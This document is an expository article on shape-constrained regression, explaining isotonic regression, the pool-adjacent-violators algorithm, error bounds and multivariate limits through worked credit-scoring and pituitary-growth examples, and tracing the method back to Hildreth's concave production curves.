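# Shape-Constrained Regression, Isotonic Models and Monotonicity in Explainable AI

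## Regression functions and constraints on their shape

Shape-constrained regression methods fit a curve to data while requiring the curve to keep a specified shape. The usual requirement is monotonicity, which means that as an input rises, the output may only rise or may only fall. Statisticians worked out the simplest version, isotonic regression, in the 1950s. Developers of credit and medical models now apply the same constraint to much larger machine-learning systems, and it has become a common tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable.

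A small invented case shows what the condition does. A lender sorts past borrowers by how many payments they made late, takes a hundred borrowers for each count, and records how many later defaulted (failed to repay). Three ways of fitting the five default rates, in per cent, give these results:

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed default rate | 5 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
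| Straight line | 5.4 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 15.3 | 18.6 |
| Free curve | 5 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Curve that may only rise | 5 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 20 |

The default rate falls from 14 per cent among borrowers with two late payments to 12 per cent among those with three. The straight line rises by 3.3 points for every late payment, so it cannot fit this dip and overestimates the rate for borrowers with three late payments by more than three points. Extended to 29 late payments, it predicts a default rate above 100 per cent. The unconstrained curve passes through every point, so a borrower's estimated risk falls after a third late payment. The curve constrained never to fall gives both groups a rate of 13 per cent, the average of 14 and 12, and matches the observed rates for the other three groups.

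The best treatment of the dip depends on the number of borrowers in each group, which the table does not show. With a hundred per group, the dip amounts to two people, and the standard error of the gap between two such groups (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 4.8 points, so flattening the dip looks sensible. With ten thousand per group, the same two-point dip would be more than four standard errors and would need an explanation other than chance. Perhaps the lender moves customers to easier terms after a third late payment, which the rising curve would hide.

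Lenders face this choice in practice. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used data that included 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts with 23 inputs. He required that predicted default risk never fall as any of nine of those inputs rose, on the idea that a worse payment history means more risk.

### The function behind the data

The curve that all three fits try to recover is the regression function: the average outcome for each value of the inputs. In symbols, $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ the input. For the lender, $f(3)$ is the share of defaulters among all borrowers with three late payments, past and future, and the observed 12 per cent is an estimate of it from a hundred people. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, write each observation as

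$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is an error that averages zero. A model is an estimate of $f$.

Modellers fit a model on training data and judge it on test data held back during fitting. For four of his five data sets, Koklev trained on a random 70 per cent of the records and tested on the remaining 30. For the fifth, a set of peer-to-peer loans, he trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to what a lender does in practice. Modellers hold data back to detect overfitting, in which a model follows chance patterns in its training data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe the extreme case of a model that keeps dividing patients into smaller groups until each group holds one patient. It predicts its training data perfectly but may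 fail on new patients. If the lender's dip is due to chance, the free curve overfits in the same way.

One protection against overfitting is to choose a formula in advance. A parametric model has a fixed number of unknowns; a straight line has two, whether the lender has five hundred borrowers or five million. A nonparametric model assumes no such formula, and its fit can grow more detailed as data accumulate, but the user must usually choose a tuning parameter, such as how many neighbouring points to average over. Samworth (2025), in *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints*, places shape constraints "somewhere in the middle". The set of rising curves is too rich to describe with a finite number of unknowns, yet finding the best one often needs no tuning.

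### The main shapes

A function is **increasing** if

$$u \le v \;\Rightarrow\; f(u) \le f(v).$$

A regression function $f$ is increasing if $x \le x'$ implies $f(x) \le f(x')$. This allows flat stretches, so "increasing" means "never falling". For fitted values $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, listed in order of the input, the condition is $\theta_1 \le \theta_2 \le \dots \le \theta_n$. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) gives the example of a drug whose predicted toxicity should not fall as the dose rises. The function is decreasing if $x \le x'$ implies $f(x) \ge f(x')$, as is usually the case for demand as a function of price. With several inputs the definition needs more care, because two cases may have no clear order, as when one borrower has more late payments and another has more debt.

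A function is **convex** if, for every $u$ and $v$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v) \le \alpha f(u) + (1-\alpha) f(v).$$

A regression function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve, or equivalently, if its slope never decreases. The average wait in a queue is an example. Suppose customers arrive at random, one a minute on average, at a single counter that can serve $x$ of them a minute. Under the standard textbook assumptions, the average wait before service is $1/(x(x-1))$ minutes, which is 4.2 minutes at a service rate of 1.2, 2.6 at 1.3 and 1.8 at 1.4. Each equal increase in the service rate saves less time than the one before. The wait also decreases as the service rate rises, but a convex function can fall and then rise.

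A function is **concave** if it satisfies the convexity inequality in reverse, so that its slope never rises. Diminishing returns are a common example, as when the tenth worker on a small farm adds less to the harvest than the second did. Shapes can also be combined, and Guntuboyina and Sen mention that economic theory takes utility, the satisfaction a person gets from wealth or goods, to be both increasing and concave.

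A sequence of values is **single-peaked** (statisticians say "unimodal") if for some position $m$

$$\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_m \ge \theta_{m+1} \ge \dots \ge \theta_n.$$

Crop yield plausibly rises and then falls with rainfall, since both drought and flooding ruin a field. Chatterjee and Lafferty (2015) point out in *Adaptive Risk Bounds in Unimodal Regression* that increasing and decreasing sequences are special cases of single-peaked ones, with the peak at one end. For example, the least-squares single-peaked fit to the lender's figures is again 5, 9, 13, 13, 20, which peaks at the end, at the fourth late payment.

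There is always exactly one best least-squares fit when the fitted values must be increasing, convex or concave, but there may be several when they must be single-peaked and the peak can be anywhere. For example, the data 1, 0, 1 have two equally good single-peaked fits, a rising fit of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and a falling fit of 1, 0.5, 0.5.

### Between a formula and no assumption

Requiring a regression function to be non-decreasing is a weaker assumption than specifying its formula, because many formulas satisfy it, including upward-sloping lines, S-curves, logarithms and rising step functions. The analyst chooses the direction and estimates the rest of the shape from the data.

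Monotonicity is still a strong requirement compared with none. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, and only one of those is increasing. The review *Isotonic and Convex Regression* (2025) simulates a single-server queue at many service rates between 1.2 and 1.3 and records the average wait of the first 5,000 customers at each. The raw averages had a mean squared error of 0.2743 around the true curve. Fitting the monotone curve closest to them cut the error to 0.0596, with no information added except the direction. The example is favourable because queueing theory proves that waits shorten as service speeds up, and there is no comparable proof about late payments.

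Brunel (2017), in *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets*, calls smoothness a quantitative assumption, whereas shape constraints are usually qualitative. Assuming that a curve never falls involves no number, but assuming that it is smooth means assuming something like a limit on how sharply it bends. Analysts rarely know this limit, so they estimate a suitable setting from the data, which adds some computation and complexity.

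A function can be increasing without being smooth, like a staircase, or smooth without being increasing, like a wave. A fit that uses shape alone often looks like a staircase, so the lender's jump from 13 to 20 may come more from the method than from the borrowers. For this reason, statisticians sometimes assume both shape and smoothness. According to *Inference using shape-restricted regression splines* (2008), when both assumptions are justified, the choice of smoothing setting typically matters little, because monotonicity rules out peaks and valleys and convexity rules out wiggles.

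### Models with many inputs

Real lenders use dozens of inputs, and three families of model matter most for what monotonicity can do there.

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ is a fixed function that, for yes-or-no outcomes, converts a probability into a score that can take any value. Because each curve depends on one input, a reader can view the whole model as a set of plots. *BAM* (2026) describes recent versions that build the curves from boosted trees or small neural networks, but argues that these free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own. Chen and Samworth (2014), in *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints*, instead required each curve to be, for example, monotone, convex or concave, and fitted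 all the curves together without tuning parameters.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "more than two late payments?", and gives every case in a group the same prediction. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model is often very accurate on tables of data, but it may contain hundreds of trees, too many for a person to read at once.

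A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Wright and colleagues count 11,301 adjustable numbers in a modest network with ten inputs and two inner layers of 100 units each.

### Scores, plots and attributions

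Comparisons of such models often use two scores, the AUC and the Brier score. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case, here a defaulter, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, though even a woman at extremely high risk would then seem safe. The Brier score would worsen because the predicted probabilities would be far too low.

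On the lender's own 500 borrowers, 60 of whom defaulted, the AUC is 0.625 for the straight line, 0.629 for the rising curve and 0.633 for the free curve. The Brier scores are 0.1034 for the line and 0.1031 for each of the two curves, compared with 0.1056 for predicting a 12 per cent chance of default for every borrower. The free curve has the highest AUC, as expected on the data used to fit it, so data on new borrowers would be needed to tell whether its advantage is real.

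A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. For late payments, for example, the analyst sets everyone's number to 0 and averages the predictions, then does the same with 1, and so on. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the averaging can hide differences between people and that the method is unsuitable when inputs are highly correlated.

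Feature attribution divides a single prediction into amounts credited to each input. For example, a borrower's estimated risk might be eight points above average, with six points credited to late payments, three to debt and minus one to income. The terms of a GAM give this division directly, on the scale of the score. Analysts need a separate method for other models, and SHAP is the best known.

### What people claim for monotone models

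The most common claim is that monotone models are easier to understand. Koklev concludes that well-chosen constraints can often "deliver interpretability with small accuracy losses", and Krasnov and colleagues cite transparency, since the direction of each constrained input's effect is fixed before training. The constraints do fix that direction, but Koklev's experiments measured accuracy, not whether a loan officer or a rejected applicant understands the model better as a result.

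Some papers claim that monotone models are fairer. *MonoCon* (2025) says monotone neural networks play a crucial role in "ensuring fairness and interpretability" in high-stakes uses. The clearest example is at the level of the individual, where a borrower who pays off debt should not get a worse score for it. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) considers this a real protection in credit scoring but not a fairness guarantee, because a monotone score can still make more errors for one group of people than for another. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) treats monotonicity as a regulatory requirement in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Koklev describes looser rules for European credit, where duties to explain automated decisions give firms a strong incentive to use interpretable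 models.

The remaining claim is that shape constraints make models safer. A constraint built into a model's structure holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, where accuracy on a test set reveals little. Krasnov and colleagues give this as a main reason for building monotonicity in, and *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) lists extrapolation, auditability and regulatory defensibility among the benefits of shape constraints. The lender is guaranteed that a borrower with seven late payments will never get a lower estimate than one with four, but the constraint does not determine whether the estimate for seven is 20 per cent or 90.

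## Isotonic regression: the problem, the algorithm and the error

The lender's rising curve in the previous section, which gives borrowers with two or three late payments the same default rate of 13 per cent, is an isotonic regression. It fits the data more closely than any other sequence of values that never falls. Closeness is usually measured by least squares, so the closest fit has the smallest sum of squared differences between the data and the fitted values.

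### The least-squares problem

Let the data contain $m$ distinct input values in increasing order. For the $j$-th value, write $w_j$ for the number of observations and $v_j$ for their average. Isotonic regression solves

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(v_j-\theta_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_1\le\theta_2\le\dots\le\theta_m .$$

Because of the weights, moving the fit away from the average of three hundred borrowers adds more to the sum of squares than moving it equally far from the average of three. Fitting the averages gives the same result as fitting the individual borrowers. Two borrowers with the same input must get the same fitted value, so the problem needs only one unknown per distinct input, as Geyer (2025) explains in *Stat 8054 Lecture Notes*. The scatter of individuals around their group's average adds the same amount to the sum of squares whatever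 the fit.

Teachers of the method often use eleven measurements, in millimetres, of children aged 8 to 14. Fu and Narasimhan, in *Isotonic Regression*, list them:

| Age | Measurements | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21, 23.5, 23 | 3 | 22.50 |
| 10 | 24, 21, 25 | 3 | 23.33 |
| 12 | 21.5, 22, 19 | 3 | 20.83 |
| 14 | 23.5, 25 | 2 | 24.25 |

R Documentation's *Size of pituitary fissue*, the manual page for the data, describes the quantity as the size of the pituitary fissure in girls. *Potthoff-Roy data* describes it more fully as the distance from the centre of the pituitary gland to a fissure in the skull, which matters to orthodontists because it changes as a child grows. The original 1964 study measured 11 girls and 16 boys at all four ages. The girls alone gave 44 measurements, so the eleven measurements in the table are evidently an extract. The distance should grow with age,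 but the average at 12 is 2.5 mm lower than the average at 10.

### Pooling adjacent violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, or PAVA, solves the problem by repeated averaging. It starts with a separate block for each input value. Whenever two neighbouring blocks have averages in the wrong order, it merges them into one block with their weighted average. It stops when all the averages are in order.

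In the pituitary data, the only violation at the start is between ages 10 and 12. Their six measurements add up to 132.5, so the merged block averages 22.08. That is below the 22.5 at age 8, which creates a new violation. Merging again gives a block of nine measurements that add up to 200 and average 22.22. The average at age 14 is higher, so the algorithm stops.

| Stage | Age 8 | Age 10 | Age 12 | Age 14 |
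|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 22.50 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 24.25 |
| Ages 10 and 12 merged | 22.50 | 22.08 | 22.08 | 24.25 |
| Ages 8, 10 and 12 merged | 22.22 | 22.22 | 22.22 | 24.25 |

Geyer gives a simple test of whether a fit of this kind is optimal. Within each block, the test multiplies each group's average minus its fitted value by the group's weight, and adds up the products from left to right. The fit is optimal if no running total is negative. The totals for the first block are 0.83, 4.17 and 0. A negative total would mean that the early part of a block lies below the block's value and the later part above it, so splitting the block there would bring the fit closer to the data and keep it in order.

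Software may give equal inputs different fitted values. The R package that Fu and Narasimhan use allows this by default, and on these data it returns 21 for one eight-year-old, 22.375 for the other eight children up to age 12, and 23.5 and 25 for the two fourteen-year-olds. That fit has four levels instead of two and is not a function of age. Estimating a regression function requires the option that forces ties to be equal, which gives 22.22 up to age 12 and 24.25 at age 14.

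### Two other routes to the same fit

PAVA is a procedure, but isotonic regression also has an explicit formula. To get the fitted value at position $j$, take every run of neighbouring groups that starts at or before $j$ and ends at or after it, and compute the weighted average of each run. For each starting point keep the smallest average, and then take the largest of those:

$$\hat\theta_j=\max_{i\le j}\ \min_{l\ge j}\ \frac{\sum_{r=i}^{l} w_r v_r}{\sum_{r=i}^{l} w_r}.$$

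For age 10 there are six runs:

| Run starts at age | Ends at 10 | Ends at 12 | Ends at 14 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.92 | 22.22 | 22.59 | 22.22 |
| 10 | 23.33 | 22.08 | 22.63 | 22.08 |

The larger of the two smallest averages is 22.22, as before. Guntuboyina and Sen state the formula with the minimum and maximum reversed, which gives the same number. They point out that least-squares fits under other shape constraints generally have no such explicit formula, and that this formula is why statisticians know the error of isotonic regression so precisely.

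The third method is graphical and plots the running total of the measurements against the running count of children. For the pituitary data the points are (0, 0), (3, 67.5), (6, 137.5), (9, 200) and (11, 248.5). The greatest convex minorant of these points is the highest convex curve that never passes above any of them, like a string pulled taut underneath. Here it runs straight from (0, 0) to (9, 200) and then to (11, 248.5). The slopes of the two pieces, 200/9 = 22.22 and 48.5/2 = 24.25, are the fitted values. At counts of 3 and 6 the curve is 0.83 and 4.17 below the points. These gaps are Geyer's running totals, so his test amounts to checking that the curve never passes above the data.

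### Uniqueness, speed and the choice of loss

The fit is unique because the midpoint of two sequences that never fall is another such sequence. If two different sequences tied for the smallest sum of squares, their midpoint would have a smaller one. Geometrically, the fit is the projection of the data onto a convex set, the nearest point in it, and a projection satisfies

$$\sum_j w_j(v_j-\theta_j)^2\ \ge\ \sum_j w_j(v_j-\hat\theta_j)^2+\sum_j w_j(\hat\theta_j-\theta_j)^2$$

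for every increasing sequence $\theta$. If the true averages are increasing, they can stand in for $\theta$. The fit is then never farther from the truth than the raw averages were, in weighted sum of squares, whatever the data happened to be. This explains why the monotone fit had to improve on the raw waiting times in the queueing simulation, though not by how much. The guarantee covers the total, and an individual fitted value can still be worse than the raw one.

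PAVA is fast because every merge removes a block, so there can be at most $m-1$ merges. A program that stores the weight and total of each block can merge two of them in a fixed number of operations, and after a merge it only has to look back at the block to the left. Once the data are sorted, the running time grows in proportion to the number of data points. Geyer also proves that the order of the merges doesn't change the result. With the data 3, 2, 1, merging the first pair gives 2.5 and 1, merging the second pair gives 3 and 1.5, and either way the next merge gives 2 throughout.

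The user has nothing to tune, because the data determine the width of each block. Guntuboyina and Sen compare the result to a moving average whose window is wide where the true function is nearly flat and narrow where it is steep.

The fit is also the best one under many measures of closeness other than squared error. A Bregman loss has the form

$$L(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x),$$

where $x$ is the prediction, $y$ the outcome and $\phi$ a convex function. Squared error comes from $\phi(x)=x^2$, and other choices give the logarithmic loss for probabilities and the usual loss for counts. These are the losses for which the best single prediction is the average. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2021), in *Characterizing the optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem for identifiable functionals*, show that one fit minimises all of them at once. Their argument breaks each loss into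 a mixture of elementary losses, one for each threshold, which matter only for the question of whether a prediction lies above that threshold. The isotonic fit is optimal at every threshold, so it is optimal for every mixture.

So the lender's 5, 9, 13, 13, 20 would also be the best rising curve under logarithmic loss, whereas the best straight line generally changes with the loss. Jordan and colleagues consider this useful for organisations such as weather services, whose users differ in how much each kind of mistake matters to them. If the curve has to be single-peaked instead of increasing, the best one generally does depend on the loss.

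PAVA minimises absolute error if it uses medians instead of averages, but the fit may not be unique, because a group with an even number of observations can have an interval of medians. In the pituitary data, the median fit is 22 for ages 8 to 12, and any value from 23.5 to 25 is equally good at age 14. In *Isotone Optimization in R*, de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair extend the algorithm to convex losses in general.

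### When some cases have no ranking

Suppose the lender wants estimated risk to rise with debt as well as with late payments. Borrowers then form a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others are not. We minimize the same sum of squares, but now require $\theta_i\le\theta_j$ for every pair in which $j$ ranks above $i$. The fit is still unique, and the fitted value in each block is still the average of the block's data, but the blocks are harder to find.

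Take four invented groups of equal size, with these default rates in per cent:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Few late payments | 10 | 4 |
| Many late payments | 8 | 20 |

With a partial order, the sequence of merges can change the fit. The group with few late payments and low debt should have the lowest rate, but its rate is 10 per cent and its neighbours' rates are 8 and 4 per cent. A PAVA-style procedure that first merges it with the 8 gives 9 for both. That is still above the 4, so all three groups merge at 7.33. Merging the 10 with the 4 instead gives 7 for those two and leaves the 8 alone, which respects the order and has a smaller sum of squares (18 against 18.67).

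The explicit formula survives in a more general form. An upper set is a collection of groups that contains, along with any group, every group that ranks above it, and a lower set is the reverse. On a line, an upper set is simply everything from some point onwards. The fitted value for a group $x$ is

$$\hat\theta(x)=\max_{U\ni x}\ \min_{L\ni x}\ \text{average of the data in } U\cap L,$$

where $U$ runs over upper sets and $L$ over lower sets. For the group with few late payments and low debt, the only upper set that contains it is the whole table. The lower sets that contain it have averages of 10, 9, 7, 7.33 and 10.5, and the smallest is 7. Jordan and colleagues prove a version of this formula that also covers medians and other targets.

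Computing a large fit this way is impractical because even a 100 by 100 grid has about $9\times10^{58}$ upper sets. The practical approach is quadratic programming, in which a solver minimises a quadratic function under linear inequalities. More than 25 million pairs of cells on that grid are ordered, but the 19,800 inequalities between direct neighbours imply all the others. Data scattered over several inputs lack this regular structure, and the number of inequalities needed can grow with the square of the number of observations.

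Reviewers differ somewhat on how serious the computational difficulty is. Guntuboyina and Sen report that standard solvers can handle around 100,000 observations in most shape-constrained problems. For problems with several inputs, however, *Isotonic and Convex Regression* reports good algorithms only for special cases such as grids.

A fit at the observed points also doesn't determine what to predict elsewhere. The same review gives a common rule in which a new case gets the highest fitted value among the observed cases that rank at or below it, or the lowest fitted value of all if there are none. This is the lowest prediction that respects the order, and higher ones are usually allowed. In the pituitary fit, the prediction for an eleven-year-old must be 22.22, but any value from 22.22 to 24.25 is allowed for a thirteen-year-old, and the software's convention determines which one it reports.

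### How far the fit is from the truth

The usual measure of error is the mean squared error over the observed inputs,

$$R=\frac1n\,E\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $\theta_i$ is the true average for the $i$-th and $E$ is the average over repeated samples. Its size follows from a balance between two kinds of error. Suppose the inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the truth is a line with slope $s$, and the observations scatter around it with variance $\sigma^2$. Consider a fitted step of width $h$. It averages $nh$ observations, so its level has variance $\sigma^2/(nh)$. Across the step the truth climbs by $sh$ while the fit stays level, and the mean squared gap between a sloping line and its own average is $s^2h^2/12$. Together,

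$$\text{error}(h)=\frac{s^2h^2}{12}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nh}.$$

A wider step lowers the variance but raises the bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$h=\left(\frac{6\sigma^2}{ns^2}\right)^{1/3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{error}\approx 0.83\left(\frac{\sigma^2 s}{n}\right)^{2/3}.$$

This calculation uses the best width for a known slope. Isotonic regression does not use the slope, but its steps have about the right width anyway. The true averages of two neighbouring runs of $L$ observations differ by $sL/n$, while noise shifts the difference between their observed averages by about $\sigma\sqrt{2/L}$. As long as the noise is larger, their observed averages are often in the wrong order and PAVA merges the runs. Merging becomes rare once the two are similar, which happens when $L/n$ is of the same order as the ideal $h$.

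The general bound that Guntuboyina and Sen give has the same form, with the total rise $V$ of the truth in place of the slope:

$$R\le C\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{2/3}+C\,\frac{\sigma^2\log(en)}{n},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The truth can be any increasing function, smooth or not, and the errors need only be independent with mean zero and the same finite variance. For a wide range of values of $V$, no other method can achieve a better order of error over all increasing truths with that rise.

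With 1,000 observations, a true line that rises by 1 and $\sigma=1$, the calculation gives steps of about 180 observations, so five or six steps in all, and a typical error of 0.09. With 8,000 observations, it gives eleven steps and a typical error of 0.045. The true line is the same in both cases, so the number of steps in the fitted curve reflects the sample size and the noise. Eight times as much data halves the typical error of isotonic regression, whereas an analyst who knew that the truth was a line, and fitted one, would cut the error of that fit to about a third with the same increase in data.

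The bound describes the worst case for a given rise, and many truths can be estimated with less error. Shang (2026), in *On the Instance-Specific Sharp Rates for Constrained Least Squares Estimators*, found the order of the error for each increasing truth separately, assuming normally distributed errors. For each observation $i$, let $L_i^+$ be the largest $L$ for which the truth rises by no more than $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$ over the $L$ observations starting at $i$, and define $L_i^-$ the same way for the observations ending at $i$. Then the total squared error is, up to constant factors, $\sigma^2\sum_i(1/L_i^++1/L_i^-)$. Since $\sigma^2/L$ is the variance of an average of $L$ observations, the fit performs about as well as averaging around each point over the widest window in which the truth rises by no more than the standard error of the average.

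One of Shang's examples is a truth that rises by the same amount $v$ from each observation to the next. If $v$ is larger than $\sigma$, averaging neighbours doesn't help, and the fit is about as noisy as the data. For smaller $v$, the error per observation shrinks with $v$, as $v^{2/3}$. When $v$ is below about $\sigma(\log n/n)^{3/2}$, the truth is as hard to estimate as a flat one. With 1,000 observations, that limit corresponds to a total rise of a little over half of $\sigma$.

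### The error at a single point

A loan officer who reads off the risk for one borrower cares about the error at one input, not the average over all of them. If the truth $f$ has a positive slope $f'(t)$ at the point $t$, then for large samples

$$n^{1/3}\{\hat f(t)-f(t)\}\ \approx\ \{4\sigma^2f'(t)\}^{1/3}\,\mathcal C .$$

Here $\mathcal C$ has Chernoff's distribution, the distribution of the point where a random path plus a parabola is lowest. It lies between −1 and 1 about 95 per cent of the time. In the example with 1,000 observations, the fitted value at a point in the middle is therefore within about 0.16 of the true value 95 per cent of the time. Where the true function is flat around $t$, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$.

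It is hard to construct a valid confidence interval for a fitted value because the interval depends on the slope of the true curve. That slope can't be read off the fitted curve, which is flat on every step and has no slope at the jumps. The ordinary bootstrap, which refits the curve to data sets resampled from the original, also fails here. Guntuboyina and Sen note that its intervals do not become correct even with unlimited data. The bootstrap does work if the new data are drawn from a smoothed version of the fit. Another option, which avoids estimating the slope, is to refit the curve with its value at $t$ fixed at different numbers and keep every number that does not worsen the fit too much. Published isotonic curves with ordinary bootstrap bands therefore deserve some suspicion.

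### Steps in the truth and steps in the fit

Isotonic regression does best when the truth is itself a staircase. If it has $k$ steps, the bound in Guntuboyina and Sen is

$$R\le\frac{4\sigma^2k}{n}\log\frac{en}{k}.$$

Someone who knew where the steps were could average within each step and get an error of $\sigma^2k/n$. The method has to find the steps from the data, and its error is larger only by the logarithmic factor. For small $k$ this is close to the parametric rate, the $1/n$ that a model with a fixed number of unknowns achieves, and the user does not have to tell the method that the true function has few steps.

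The steps in the fit are not necessarily steps in the true function. If the true function is flat and the errors are normal, the expected total squared error is exactly $\sigma^2(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n)$, and the sum in brackets is also the expected number of levels in the fit. For 1,000 observations the sum is about 7.5, so data in which the input has no effect typically produce a fit with seven or eight levels. These levels always rise because the method does not allow a decreasing fit.

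In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) derived the maximum number of steps an isotonic fit can have when outcomes are yes or no. The maximum is about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ for $n$ observations, and their exact formula gives 89 for 1,000 observations. The number is limited because the height of each step is the fraction of yes answers in its block. Neighbouring blocks must have different fractions, and few fractions have small denominators, so most blocks must be long. Data with ordinary noise produce far fewer steps, of the order of $n^{1/3}$ according to earlier work they cite for normal errors. The limit matters when isotonic regression is applied to predicted probabilities, which the report covers later.

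The pituitary fit has one upward step, of 2.03 mm between ages 12 and 14. The spread of the measurements within each age group suggests a standard error of about 1.3 mm for that difference, so the step is only about 1.6 standard errors high. Even this ratio overstates the evidence for the step, because the algorithm used the same data to choose where to put it. The flat stretch from 8 to 12 is no better evidence that growth stops for four years, because nine measurements were too few to reveal growth against their scatter.

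### The two ends of the curve

Fitted values are least reliable at the ends of the range. At the left end, the explicit formula reduces to the smallest of the running averages that begin with the first observation. The first observation is itself one of these averages, so the fitted value can never exceed it. With normal errors, the first observation is more than one $\sigma$ below the truth 16 per cent of the time, so the fit there is more than one $\sigma$ too low in at least 16 per cent of data sets. Collecting more data elsewhere does not help. By the same argument, the fit at the right end tends to be too high.

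Shang's windows have the same weakness, because a window near an end cannot extend beyond the data. When the true function is flat and there are 1,000 observations, the ten at each end make up 2 per cent of the data but contribute 39 per cent of his sum. The problem is worst when each input has one observation. In the lender's table, the group at each end has a hundred borrowers, so $\sigma$ is the standard error of a group average and the bias is modest.

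*Isotonic and Convex Regression* lists this overfitting at the boundary among the method's main practical problems. One remedy is to limit the range of the fitted values, but someone has to choose the limits, so the method is no longer free of tuning. Without such a remedy, we should expect chance alone to produce a very low first step or a very high last step in the fitted curve. In credit or medicine, the people on these steps, rated safest and most at risk, are often the cases that matter most.

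### More than one input

With several inputs the error shrinks more slowly. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studies functions that are increasing in each of $d$ inputs, with normal errors. For two or more inputs, the worst-case mean squared error of isotonic regression is of order $n^{-1/d}$, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for one input. No other estimator has a faster worst-case rate.

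The reason is that some pairs have no ranking. In a square grid with one observation per cell, no cell on the diagonal where one input rises as the other falls ranks above any other. If the true function is 0 on the side where both inputs are low and 1 on the side where both are high, any pattern of zeros and ones on the diagonal respects the order. The constraint therefore does not help estimate those cells, and each has only one noisy observation. A grid of $n$ cells in $d$ dimensions has roughly $n^{1-1/d}$ such cells, each with an error that does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the average error over the grid is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$.

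Halving the typical error takes about 8 times the data with one input, 16 times with two and 64 times with three. With nine inputs, the number that Koklev constrained in the Taiwanese credit card data, it takes about 260,000 times the data. These are worst cases. Simple true functions are again easier to estimate, but the advantage is smaller than before. For $d$ of three or more, a true function that is constant on each of $k$ rectangular pieces gives an error of order $(k/n)^{2/d}$, and Han and colleagues prove that the least-squares fit converges no faster than $n^{-2/d}$ even when the true function is completely flat.

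*Isotonic and Convex Regression* suggests that this deterioration partly explains why few people use isotonic regression with many inputs. The fitted surface can then have many small level regions, and the fitted value in most of them will be an average of only a few cases.

If we also assume that the truth is a sum of one increasing curve per input, as in a monotone generalised additive model, the least-squares fit recovers the $n^{-2/3}$ rate of a single input, with a constant that depends on $d$. Such a sum cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Han and colleagues give the example of genetics, where researchers generally accept that the effects on traits such as height or disease are monotone but have found additive structures inadequate in several instances.

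## How order restrictions entered statistics and which models followed

Shape constraints entered statistics in the mid-1950s, when researchers in several fields had data on relationships whose direction or curvature they were sure of but whose formula they did not know. For example, an agricultural economist may be confident that each extra bag of fertiliser adds less to the harvest than the one before, without knowing whether the yield curve is a parabola, a logarithm or something else.

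### Hildreth's production curves

Hildreth (1954), in *Point Estimates of Ordinates of Concave Functions*, studied production functions, which give the output that a producer gets from each quantity of an input. He assumed only non-increasing returns, meaning that the gain from an extra unit of input never grows, and estimated the height of the curve at each observed input. For inputs $x_1<\dots<x_n$ and normally distributed errors, his method minimises $\sum_i(y_i-\theta_i)^2$ subject to

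$$\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1}{x_2-x_1}\ \ge\ \frac{\theta_3-\theta_2}{x_3-x_2}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \frac{\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}}{x_n-x_{n-1}} .$$

Concave regression requires the slopes of the fitted curve to be non-increasing, whereas isotonic regression orders its levels. Requiring non-decreasing slopes instead gives convex regression.

Suppose four plots that received 0, 1, 2 and 3 bags of fertiliser yield 2.0, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.4 tonnes. The gains are 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0, so the third bag appears to add more than the second. Isotonic regression leaves these yields unchanged because they never fall. The concave fit is 2.0, 2.9, 3.6 and 4.3, with gains of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Joining the fitted points gives a curve made of straight pieces instead of steps.

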